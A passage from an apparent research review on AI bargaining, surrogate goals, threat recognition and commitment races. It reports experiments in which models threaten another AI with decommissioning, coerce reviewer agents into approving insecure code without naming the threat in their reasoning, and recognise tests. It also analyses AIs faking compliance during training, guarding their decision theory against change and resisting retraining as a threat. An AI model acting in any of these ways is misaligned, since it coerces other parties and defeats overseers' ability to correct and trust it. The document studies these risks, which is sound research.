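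Kovařík accepted the distinction but did not know how to make the stronger promise. Once SPIs are common, a world without them would have had a different history, and it may be unclear who the merchant would be. This is the problem of foreknowledge independence again. He thought it less serious for a very powerful AI than for companies that keep replacing the AIs that negotiate for them.

Oesterheld, who knew of the assumption when he formalised SPIs, considers it less demanding. If an agent modifies itself immediately, its new goals guide everything it decides afterwards. Two people in a dispute could also hire lawyers and bind themselves to pay each lawyer according to the results under the substitute game. Even if the lawyers knew that their clients didn't care about the surrogate, they would bargain as if it mattered because their pay depended on it. Clients could spoil this, though,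 by hiring more aggressive lawyers. Oesterheld also agrees that someone who plans to hand over to an AI in 20 years could do a lot of damage by letting that prospect influence their decisions in the meantime.

His reply seems good for a single AI that adopts a surrogate goal early and keeps control of its own bargaining. It is much less reassuring for a developer who releases a new model every few months and can adjust how firm each one is.

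The same discussion led to a dispute over who commits "logically first", meaning whose choice the other side must take as given, regardless of which choice was made earlier. If the bandits settle on toy guns before the caravan fixes its policy, a causal reasoner in charge of the caravan will make it resist. If the bandits foresee this and settle on real guns, the caravan does better to give in. But if each side believes its own choice comes first, the bandits bring real guns, the caravan resists, and people get shot. Kovařík concluded that a surrogate could in this way lead to the outcome it was meant to prevent.

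The commenter answered that the whole point of the commitment is to keep the AI from becoming more resistant, and that a design that would become more resistant anyway is a bad design. Once Newcomb's predictor has filled the boxes, an agent also has an incentive to turn into one that takes both, but few people who favour taking one box count this as an objection to their view. Kovařík agreed that such a design is bad, and maintained only that SPIs will fail in more settings than their supporters expect.

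An AI that reasons causally would change its policy after the bandits had disarmed. A surrogate goal removes the incentive to do this if it really changes what the AI wants, because resisting then puts something it values at risk. A promise of concession equivalence doesn't remove that incentive, so the AI would also need a disposition to keep promises that no longer benefit it. Developers who choose the promise therefore still have to install something very like an updateless policy before rivals predict that the AI will cheat.

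Kovařík suggested that side payments might help by compensating whichever party an SPI would otherwise hurt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study payments in "token games". The players first commit to what they will really do after each result, then announce moves in a game that has no consequences of its own. The token game has the same strategic structure as the original, so they should expect to play it the same way, but with better results for everyone. Players can destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. The paper's methods substantially outperform earlier ones in experiments. An outsider might even choose the game, as in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), where a friend of two players picks between games for them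 without having to predict which of several stable outcomes they will reach.

Oesterheld himself found a gap in the justification for SPIs. Even if everyone prefers an SPI to the default way of bargaining, it doesn't follow that anyone should choose it, because a third option might be better. In the 100-unit case, the surrogate raises the original goal's average from 30 to 80 for an AI that concedes half the time. But an AI that can change its policy could refuse every threat, and it would keep all 100 against rivals who foresee the refusal.

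DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to find a transformation that improves on any program, so that an agent who prefers some third option can apply the transformation to that option too. Oesterheld has discussed splitting the decision so that an agent first adopts the surrogate goal and only then considers its other commitments. Suppose 30% of threateners commit regardless of the AI's policy but know about the surrogate, and the rest stay away from an AI that refuses. An AI that already has the surrogate goal values refusal at 70 and concession at 60, so it refuses. The stubborn threateners choose the surrogate because they lose 9 that way instead of 10, and the AI keeps all 100 units of what it originally valued. Without the surrogate, refusing would have kept an average of 70.

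## Whether developers can specify, train and demonstrate the disposition

Refusal rules and surrogate goals work only if the AI recognises threats. Developers therefore have to specify what counts as a threat and train the AI to respond as intended. This disposition has to survive later training and the AI's own attempts to change itself, and rivals have to be able to tell that the AI has it.

### What counts as a threat

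A threatener who says "give me 40 units or I will destroy your 100" and a merchant who says "give me 40 units or you won't get this machine" both attach a bad consequence to refusal. The difference seems to be that the threatener makes refusing worse than it would otherwise have been, while the merchant makes accepting better. Whether a proposal is a threat therefore depends on a baseline, which is what would have happened to the target otherwise.

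Under a test Robert Nozick proposed in 1969, a proposal is a threat if it makes refusing worse for the target than refusing would have been in the normal and expected course of events. He noted that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book on coercion, used a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than the target has a right to be.

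The two baselines give different answers in cases that an AI could easily meet.

| Proposal | A threat compared with what usually happens? | A threat compared with what the target has a right to? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier with no contract raises its price, and will stop supplying an AI that doesn't pay | Yes | No |
| An extortionist who has collected payments for years, and always punished refusal, demands the next one | No | Yes |
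| A creditor will sue unless the AI pays a debt | No | No |
| An overseer will retrain an AI unless it complies | Depends on past practice | Depends on the overseer's authority |

The predictive baseline fails badly in the second case. Once extortion becomes routine, punishment is what usually follows a refusal, so an AI using this baseline would stop recognizing the demands as threats.

The overseer is a harder case. Under the predictive test, the overseer is giving a warning if developers routinely retrain models that disobey, because retraining is then the normal course of events, and making a threat if they have never done so. A new kind of AI has no such history to consult. Under the moral test, the overseer is not making a threat, because a developer presumably may retrain its own model for refusing a legitimate instruction. Someone who had stolen the model, or an employee who wanted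 help to hide a fraud, would have no such right.

The moral test gives more sensible answers, but an AI can only apply it if it has views about rights. An AI that came to believe it had a right to keep its present values would see all retraining as a threat, so its disposition to refuse threats would lead it to resist oversight. Developers could explicitly exempt legitimate oversight, but threateners would then have a reason to pose as overseers.

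Another test avoids moral questions by looking at the threatener's motives. It counts a threat as committed if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A supplier that can sell its computing time elsewhere for the higher price is not making such a threat, and neither is a developer who would want to retrain a disobedient model anyway. But a shop that prosecutes someone for stealing a $20 item may spend far more than $20, so the test would count some ordinary law enforcement as a committed threat. Like graded refusal, the test also requires the AI to know the other side's payoffs, which a threatener can misrepresent.

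Sometimes it is hard to tell from a message's wording whether it is a threat or a warning. In *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) put AI models in an office scenario where a second AI, Atlas, declines to do a task. One model wrote to Atlas, "If you continue to refuse, this instance will be decommissioned and replaced." Ozerov, commenting on the study, pointed out that a generous reader could take this as a helpful warning, because the scenario specified that Atlas would be decommissioned if it failed. The message is a threat if the sender decides whether Atlas is decommissioned, but it may be a helpful warning if someone else does.

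Developers will probably have to rely on a rough rule with many examples, and different models may apply the rule differently. In a project Anthropic describes, researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The researchers also found contradictions and ambiguities in the written specification they assessed.

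Ambiguity matters more in this rule than in most, because a threatener can choose its wording. Suppose an AI refuses a committed threat in 19 of 20 phrasings, but mistakes the other for a friendly warning and concedes. Its average concession rate is 5%, well below the 20% at which threats become profitable in the 100-unit threat case. But a threatener who finds that one phrasing will succeed every time. Developers therefore need the concession rate to be low even for the most effective wording, and that rate is much harder to measure than the average.

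### How language models respond to threats

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports the most direct attempt to give language models a chosen response to threats. The researchers wanted a model to react to a threat to burn the threatener's own money exactly as it reacts to an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company will spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it will burn its own money instead. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would do something irrelevant, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

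The researchers found two problems in preliminary trials. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, so the researchers had to write a longer prompt to get varied behaviour. Many models, including strong ones, also gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that pointless threats are rare in training text. If someone in a story threatens to bake very salty bread, the target usually has some reason to care. The first result means that developers who want flat refusal may need to train some models only a little. The second suggests that a model's concessions may have little to do with how much harm the threat would do, whereas graded refusal requires them to depend on that harm.

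The team then compared ways of installing the surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea. Another was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. A third used three separate queries, in which a model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. The team also tried this with a model fine-tuned to translate. To check for side effects, they used 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

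| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when no one makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering at once | Much worse | Over 10% |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Much worse | Just over 5% |
| Three separate queries | Close second | 1–5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |

A fairly small amount of training can produce a specific response to a specific kind of threat. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on only 69 scenarios, and fine-tuning worked better with its own answers to ordinary threats than with answers from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers chose to match the model's responses to the two kinds of threat because they thought this was harder than also making it less likely to concede to ordinary threats. They expect their methods to extend easily to the latter, which is encouraging for early installation because a refusal rule requires the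 model to concede less often.

The evidence is limited because the models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old and could only give in or not give in. A real target could call the police, repair the damage or make a counter-offer, and the paper acknowledges that the right response to a surrogate threat is much less clear in that case. The 32 test scenarios came from the same collection as the training scenarios, and nobody in them tried different wordings to find one that worked. According to the paper, a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an average error of about 3 percentage points. That would be too large for an AI that is supposed to concede 19% of the time when conceding 20% of the time makes threats profitable.

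Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how well AI agents can coerce each other. In three of their five settings, one agent asked a reviewer agent to approve a proposal that broke the rules, such as code with a security weakness. The reviewer had a written policy for judging the proposal. In the coercion runs, the first agent was instructed to coerce the reviewer and had tools for doing so, some that disrupted the reviewer's work and others that put a named person at risk of financial harm or a damaged reputation. The reviewer saw an alert when the first agent used one of these tools, so it could tell that the threats were not empty.

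Instructing the agent to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. Among runs where the agent tried coercion and followed its instructions, the increase was about 15 points. Smith and colleagues suspect that this figure is too high, and an alternative analysis put the effect at about 6. Even the smaller figures may overstate the effect of threats, because an agent told to coerce could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. In one setting, a review of data protection rules, coercion had no detectable effect.

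These reviewers were therefore fairly hard to coerce, even without being trained for it in the experiment. But they had a document that told them what to reject, and they lost little by following it. An AI bargaining over its owner's property has no such document and may lose everything by refusing. In a fourth setting, where two agents negotiated a meeting time, negotiations that ended without a deal largely offset the gains from coercion. Most models that used coercion made explicit threats, yet no reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. Either the threats had no influence, or the reviewers left that influence out of their explanations. Developers who check for threat resistance by reading a model's explanations could therefore miss threats that worked.

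Pressure from an authority may work better than threats from an equal. In an experiment modelled on a classic study of human obedience, language models complied with an authority's instructions while expressing distress, and were vulnerable to gradually escalating demands. When models refused, they sometimes ignored the required answer format, so the software discarded the refusal and asked again, and the model might comply on the next attempt.

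A retry of this kind could ruin a carefully trained disposition. Suppose an AI concedes 15% of the time, which is low enough to deter the threatener in the 100-unit case. If half of its refusals are in the wrong format and the software keeps asking until it gets a valid answer, the overall concession rate becomes

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.425) ≈ 26%,

and threatening the AI is profitable again. So developers have to test the whole system, including the software around the model.

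The office experiment by Brazilek and colleagues measured models' willingness to make threats. It did not test when models give in, because Atlas, their conversation partner, always declined. In the basic version, six models each had 30 conversations with Atlas, without instructions to apply pressure. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60. In a version that hid the scale for rating pressure, describing the model as Atlas's manager instead of its peer raised the number of conversations with such threats from 109 to 166 out of 240 for the first four models.

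The scenarios were designed to provoke threats, so these rates probably exceed those in ordinary use. The models had no means of carrying out a threat, and none had committed itself to doing so. DeepSeek threatened a shutdown in nearly every conversation but often went back to polite requests in the longer ones. An AI that kept refusing would do well against such a threatener. Adding an instruction not to coerce eliminated the existential threats from all six models. If one sentence can stop models from making threats, a sentence from a careless operator might also stop them from resisting threats, though the study didn't test this.

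Asking models what they would do would be much easier than staging threats, but how well their answers predict behaviour seems to depend on the behaviour. In tests of five frontier models, researchers measured which entities each model preferred and then watched what it did for a simulated user. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often when asked to recommend donations to entities they liked less. Results for performance on other tasks were mixed. A model's opinion about extortion might therefore predict the advice it gives to a victim better than it predicts what the model does when its own task is at stake. The same caution applies to attitudes towards Newcomb's problem, including Kimi K2.6's shift towards CDT.

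Written rules also predict a model's behaviour imperfectly. OpenAI measures how often its GPT models comply with its Model Spec, a public document that describes their intended behaviour. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures average over every kind of behaviour, so they don't show how often the models concede to threats. But if a model followed a refusal rule 87% of the time, it would deter a threatener who loses 10 by carrying out the threat but not one who loses 1, and if it followed the rule 72% of the time, it would deter neither.

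Research on how models reason about commitments is at an earlier stage. In the agenda, DiGiovanni proposes testing whether models recommend irreversible commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether models can recognise an SPI and whether they look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with conversations and progress to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds a workflow and a rough account of which answers are unambiguously bad.

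Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on initial tests and says that very limited capacity is holding the work back. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. According to the agenda, clear failures will probably appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how much current models reveal about future ones. Developers who want to install a surrogate goal currently have better evidence that they can train the response than that the model understands the reason for it.

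### Whether the disposition would last

Developers who train a disposition early will usually go on to train the model for other things. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Safety training persisted when agents were then trained to be more helpful, although the researchers had expected safety to degrade dramatically. The 16 open-weight models they tested (which anyone can download) were unsafe to begin with. These models had a "bias for action", typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed. An agent with this habit might pay a threatener before checking whether the threat was real. Resistance to threats may not persist as well as the safe behaviour in that study, because an AI has a strategic reason to drop it.

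A capable AI might also resist the training deliberately. Many researchers worry that an AI with long-term goals will notice that training is about to change them, and behave as its developers want until training ends so that it can pursue its original goals afterwards. A 2025 argument called decision-theory guarding extends this worry to the way an AI makes decisions. An AI that follows one decision theory will usually judge, by that theory's standards, that switching to another would make it less effective, so it has a reason to resist the switch even if the developers don't want to change its goals.

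One reply was that agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) often welcome a change if predictors will examine them afterwards. Such an agent would therefore resist changes only to its exception for old commitments, as in self-repair.

Such an AI would cooperate with most of the training. It could refuse every threat in training, where the threats are invented, but after release concede to a rival who had committed to its threat long before. It would pass all the developers' tests unless they staged a threat that it believed was both real and long-standing.

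This gives developers a reason to act early that doesn't depend on what rivals know. A model has to understand its own training quite well before it can guard its decision theory against change. The argument's proponent expected models to start guarding their decision theory later in training than their goals, because the reasoning is more abstract. Models would therefore be less likely to guard it at all, but more likely to succeed if they did, since they would be more capable by then. Developers would want to install the disposition before that point, though a model too simple to guard its decision theory may also be too simple to understand what a committed threat is. They could instead rely on making the model corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it, but they would have to get it to accept changes to both its decision theory and its goals.

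An updateless policy should give the AI less reason to change itself. Demski and two co-authors proved several versions of this claim in 2025. The simplest is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, based on how well the policy does under the agent's prior. They assume the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it came to behave that way. Then for every policy that involves the agent rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewrite. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

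No real agent can work out its response to every possible situation in advance. The other theorems therefore concern an agent that chooses one response at a time, still judging each response by its prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time. It would then be better off rewriting itself to press green both times.

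One theorem assumes that the agent never falls into such traps. Another replaces this with several narrower assumptions, including that each rewrite can alter only one response and that the agent knows how valuable its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski compares this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and calls the results mathematical sketches.

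These theorems support installing a general updateless policy instead of attaching a refusal rule to a causal reasoner, but they apply only when the fairness assumption holds. It fails for Yudkowsky's rival, which responds to who wrote a program as well as to what the program does. It also fails if a threatener rewards an AI for altering its code.

An agent that preserves its policy will do so even if the policy is bad. Demski calls the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because its early beliefs can be almost anything. Ideally, such an agent would use later information wherever this is safe. In one version of Counterfactual Mugging, the agent is asked to pay $10 if a coin lands heads and can win $100 if it lands tails. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias, but first watches some practice tosses.

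If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. By analogy, an AI could safely use whatever evidence about threateners its rivals took into account when they predicted it. Nobody has yet shown how to build an agent with limited computing power that reliably does this.

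Developers could also forbid the AI to change its values without human approval. This would help protect an installed disposition, but DiGiovanni points out that if a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it is impossible to consult a human. A threatener, or the AI itself, could try to exploit any such exception.

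### Evidence that would convince a rival

Even a disposition that developers have specified and trained successfully deters only rivals who know about it. In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a reader argued that smart agents using logical decision theory (LDT) would solve fair bargaining on their own, and that with the right policy, threatening them would be irrational. DiGiovanni replied that someone who expected a different policy may already have committed to a threat.

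Developers could publish the policy, but as with published training plans, they have an incentive not to follow it. Suppose 10% of threateners commit regardless, and the rest stay away from any AI they believe will refuse. An AI that refuses averages 90 units. An AI that concedes, but that everyone believes will refuse, averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, so pretending to refuse yields a higher average than refusing.

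Rivals could test the AI themselves if they can rent it. In the 100-unit case, a rival wants to know whether the concession rate is above 20%. An AI that conceded exactly 20% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of refusing 14 threats in a row, so 14 straight refusals are fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. If the threatener would lose only 1 unit by carrying out a threat, the rate has to be below about 2.4%, and the same confidence takes about 120 refusals in a row.

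This calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way when the threat is real. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 25% chance that the AI recognises tests, refuses in all of them and would concede in earnest. However many refusals the rival collects, it still expects to gain

0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10 = 2.5

by committing, so it commits. The suspicion isn't far-fetched. In the office experiment by Brazilek and colleagues, DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 10 of 30 conversations.

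The same difficulty applies to developers' own safety reports. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether one system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive. nostalgebraist was less worried about deception than many readers, and partly trusted the model because of direct experience with it, but a rival with money at stake may want more evidence than that.

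A history of refusing real threats would be stronger evidence of the disposition. Each time a threatener carries out its threat, the refusing AI ends up 60 units worse off than if it had conceded, so an AI that is only pretending to have the disposition is unlikely to keep refusing for long. But an AI that really has the disposition loses just as much each time while building its record, and if the disposition deters everyone, it never gets to build one.

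Rivals might learn more from how developers built the system. Outside auditors could confirm that training included the disposition and that nobody removed it later, though they would still have to judge how it would generalise to a real threat. In the method with three separate queries, if the first two steps work perfectly, the model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat, so it must respond as it would to an ordinary one. A rival could read the code that connects the steps, which is much easier than interpreting a trained network. Developers could build refusal in a similar way, with a program that blocks any payment once a model has flagged a threat. The rival would still need assurance that the owner won't replace the program when a threat arrives.

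Outsiders can check some commitments only after they have been kept or broken. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg, 2025) studies how such commitments can support SPIs, and also considers settings where players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. A threatener has to decide before it can check, so the later check helps only if breaking the commitment carries a penalty. In the 100-unit case, developers could deposit more than 60 units of the AI's resources with an outsider, who keeps the deposit if the AI ever pays a threatener. Conceding would then cost the AI more than it saves, so even a causal reasoner that counts the deposit as its own would refuse. A rival would need to verify only the deposit and its terms, not the AI's psychology. But the AI would have a reason to make payments in secret, and the contract would have to specify which payments count as concessions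 to a threat.

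## How early commitment can make a system needlessly intransigent

Even an AI that recognises threats, refuses them reliably and can prove this to rivals may do badly, because some of the parties it meets will also have made binding commitments, and each side may sincerely regard the other's terms as extortion. An AI is intransigent if it refuses a demand when accepting would have been better and would not have encouraged anyone to exploit it. The earlier developers fix what their AI will refuse, the less they know about the demands it will face, so early commitment makes intransigence more likely.

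### Why each party commits too soon

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo starts from a trade-off. An agent that waits to commit can learn more about the world and other agents, while one that commits early can influence agents that are still learning about it. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming most of a growing pot or passing. Both do well if they pass for a long time, but each wants to claim the pot one turn before the other does. If both reason this way, the first player claims it immediately, while it is still small. Similarly, all agents would gain if everyone thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing slightly before the rest.

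Agents that commit early do so when they know too little, and they can't take their commitments back. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it. When Kokotajlo first learned about updateless policies, he resolved to follow one, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. An AI that can edit its own code can make such commitments binding.

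Kokotajlo argues that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could still make a commitment without foreseeing its bad outcome, because the pressure to hurry affects when the AI chooses. It could eventually become much wiser than its developers and still bind itself before it had thought of the consideration that mattered.

People might also object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that humans find it hard to bind themselves for life, and that they often resist bullies because giving in would invite more bullying. An AI might be harder to retaliate against, and it might not expect to meet enough powerful agents for its reputation to matter. Humans also do worse where no government keeps order.

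In comments on the post, Kokotajlo was more hopeful. He wrote that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. He also thought that real AIs would probably not start out as the pure consequentialists in his argument, unless someone built them that way. Like humans, they would have picked up defences against exploitation from their history. These defences should reduce outright extortion, but they also mean that many AIs may start with ideas about what counts as bullying that nobody has checked against one another.

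### Two ideas of bullying

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

Suppose the two AIs have 100 units of computing time to divide, and party 2 can use at most 50 of them. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Writing u1 and u2 for what they receive, the possible deals are those with

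u1 + u2 ≤ 100 and u2 ≤ 50.

The Nash solution maximises the product u1 × u2, which gives each party 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Party 1 could get at most 100 and party 2 at most 50, so party 1 receives twice as much, about 66.7 units against 33.3.

Both solutions are defensible. If party 2 could use all 100 units, both would give an even split. A supporter of the Nash solution can argue that being unable to use units it was never going to receive should not reduce party 2's share. A supporter of Kalai-Smorodinsky can answer that an even split gives party 2 everything it could want, but party 1 only half of what it could want.

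If party 1 insists on 66.7 units and party 2 insists on 50, their demands exceed the 100 available, so they fight. Both end with 0, or less if they also punish each other. Either could have avoided the fight by accepting the other's demand, which would have left party 1 with 50 or party 2 with 33.3. This would not have rewarded extortion, since neither was attempting it. Kokotajlo remarks that if an AI with good values ended up in many fights like this, its makers would wish they had built one that cared only about paperclips.

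Whether the parties fight depends on which of them holds which standard.

| Party 1's standard | Party 2's standard | Least that each accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 50 and 50 | They agree |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 and 33.3 | They agree |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 and 33.3 | They agree, with 16.7 units to spare |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 66.7 and 50 | They fight |

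Two AIs fight only if each holds the standard that favours it. Developers who already know their AI's bargaining position will probably find the standard that favours it more convincing. A developer who doesn't yet know whether its AI will be party 1 or party 2 has no selfish reason to prefer either standard, so installing one early has an advantage here. But if two developers settle in good faith on different standards, and their AIs are equally likely to end up in either position, the AIs will still fight in half of their encounters.

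Graded refusal would limit the damage. If party 1 demands 66.7 units, party 2 can accept with a probability just below 50/66.7, or 75%. Party 1 then averages slightly less than the 50 units that party 2 considers fair, so it gains nothing from the unfair demand, however early it committed to it. Party 2 averages about 25 units, and the two parties waste, on average, about a quarter of the computing time instead of all of it. Yudkowsky made essentially this argument in reply to Kokotajlo. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a counterpart who seems committed.

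A commenter who works on safe Pareto improvements objected that the counterpart can reason in the same way, fear that compromising will reduce its bargaining power, and adopt its own rule against yielding. Refusing some of its demands then wastes resources without changing its behaviour. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, doubted that a good solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

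### Different priors

Soto argued in 2024 that two AIs that agree perfectly about fairness can still clash if they expect different things of each other. An agent with an updateless policy chooses its commitments based on its prior, so if it starts out believing that others usually give way, it will commit to being aggressive. If several agents believe this about one another, they all commit and end up in the conflict that each thought unlikely.

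In the computing example, each party can either bind itself now to the standard that favours it or wait. If both wait, they settle halfway between the two solutions. If only one binds itself, the other gives way.

| | Party 2 waits | Party 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 waits | 58.3 and 41.7 | 50 and 50 |
| Party 1 commits | 66.7 and 33.3 | 0 and 0 |

Let x be the chance, by party 1's prior, that party 2 commits. Committing is worth 66.7(1 − x) to party 1, while waiting is worth

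58.3(1 − x) + 50x.

Party 1 does better by committing if the chance x that party 2 commits is below 1/7, or about 14%. For party 2, the threshold is 20%. If each puts the other's chance of committing at 10%, party 1 expects 60 units from committing and 57.5 from waiting, while party 2 expects 45 from committing and about 40.8 from waiting. Each therefore commits, risking getting nothing for an expected gain of less than 5 units. Both end up with nothing, although each made the right choice given its prior.

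Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid this. Soto thinks this is a good rule of thumb for tasks of a fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. But he thinks bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve because the copy improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a little more. Soto gave less than a 50% chance that superintelligences will coordinate easily from the start, without commitment races.

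One commenter on Soto's essay thought that updateless agents should never race. An agent in Chicken that learns its counterpart has committed to going straight can still go straight itself, often enough that the counterpart would have done better to cooperate. The commenter suggested that each side write a program that first looks for a joint plan that both sides consider best. If there is none, the program holds the counterpart to slightly less than the counterpart would have received under the plan the program considers best. The commenter acknowledged that the first step works only if the two sides have compatible ideas of what is best. Soto asked what would stop the counterpart from punishing ideas of fairness that were too far from its own. In the computing example, each AI would then be holding the other to less than its minimum, which is how the war started.

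Another commenter questioned whether either AI can commit first, arguing that both are algorithms and that what each will output is already a mathematical fact, however long it takes to calculate. Soto agreed that this is strange, but replied that neither AI knows its own output until it has finished calculating. Until then, it may believe that choosing aggression makes the other more likely to yield, perhaps because the other is simulating it, and this belief is enough to start a race to commit.

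It is also unclear whether competition would weed out such agents. Soto compares an agent that fixes its policy early to a gambler who stakes everything on the bet with the highest expected winnings. Gamblers who stake only part of their money tend to last longer, and agents that adapt to their counterparts might likewise outlast those that don't. But agents that always adapt could lose most of what they have to bullies, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. He agreed with one reader that the obstacle cannot be removed in principle, but thought practical measures might make it much smaller.

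### Whether the race has a deadline

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The post considers AIs on opposite sides of the universe, which can learn about each other only through simulations. Each AI can decline to simulate the other until it has chosen its commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes, provided its reasoning stays simple enough for the other to simulate.

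Each side then commits without having seen the other's choice, so their demands may still overlap. The post suggests a rule that limits the loss when the overlap is small. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The second penalty reduces both shares, which triggers more of it, until each side is left with 47%. Without the second penalty, a side could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the other side asked for only 30%, and lose nothing if the other side asked for more.

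The rule is much harsher when the disagreement is large. If both sides demand D%, where D is at least 50, each ends up with

200 − 3D

per cent of the pie. Demands of 55% leave each side with 35%, demands of 60% leave 20%, and demands of two-thirds leave nothing. In the computing example, the same rule would leave party 1 with 33.3 units and party 2 with 16.7. This is half of what was available, and a good deal better than war, but both would have done better by accepting the other's terms.

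The post's author lost confidence in the solution within days. The day after publication, the author put the chance that it works at 75%, because an AI might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to influence it. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI following the advice never yields to a "rock", meaning an agent that has bound itself to an ultimatum. But the AI seems to do better if it makes an exception for rocks that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception, since yielding to them can't make them more common. If everyone adds this exception, however, agents that bind themselves before learning about it win, and the race to commit early begins again.

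A causal reasoner makes the same exception for old threats when it repairs itself. Here the exception appears in an AI that has as much time as it wants, which suggests that haste is only part of the problem. The claim about time is also weaker for AIs on Earth, because a system that trains on public text can hardly avoid learning about its rivals before it settles its own policy. The author still thought that the pie rule might keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster, and this more modest claim seems right.

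### Commitments that can be revised

A different remedy is to let the AI revise a commitment, but only for certain reasons. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that binds itself and later discovers a possibility it had never conceived of. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan regardless. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility, then switches to the best policy under that prior that is still open to it. Ordinary evidence about which situation it is in still doesn't change its prior.

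One example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first and foresees how she will respond. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor goes straight only if it foresees that she will swerve. As long as Alice knows only of normal predictors, her best policy is always to go straight.

There are also "crazy" predictors, who go straight whatever Alice does. If the chance of meeting one is c, she loses 10c on average by always going straight. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, every predictor will go straight and she will lose 1. She should therefore be willing to swerve if c is above 10%.

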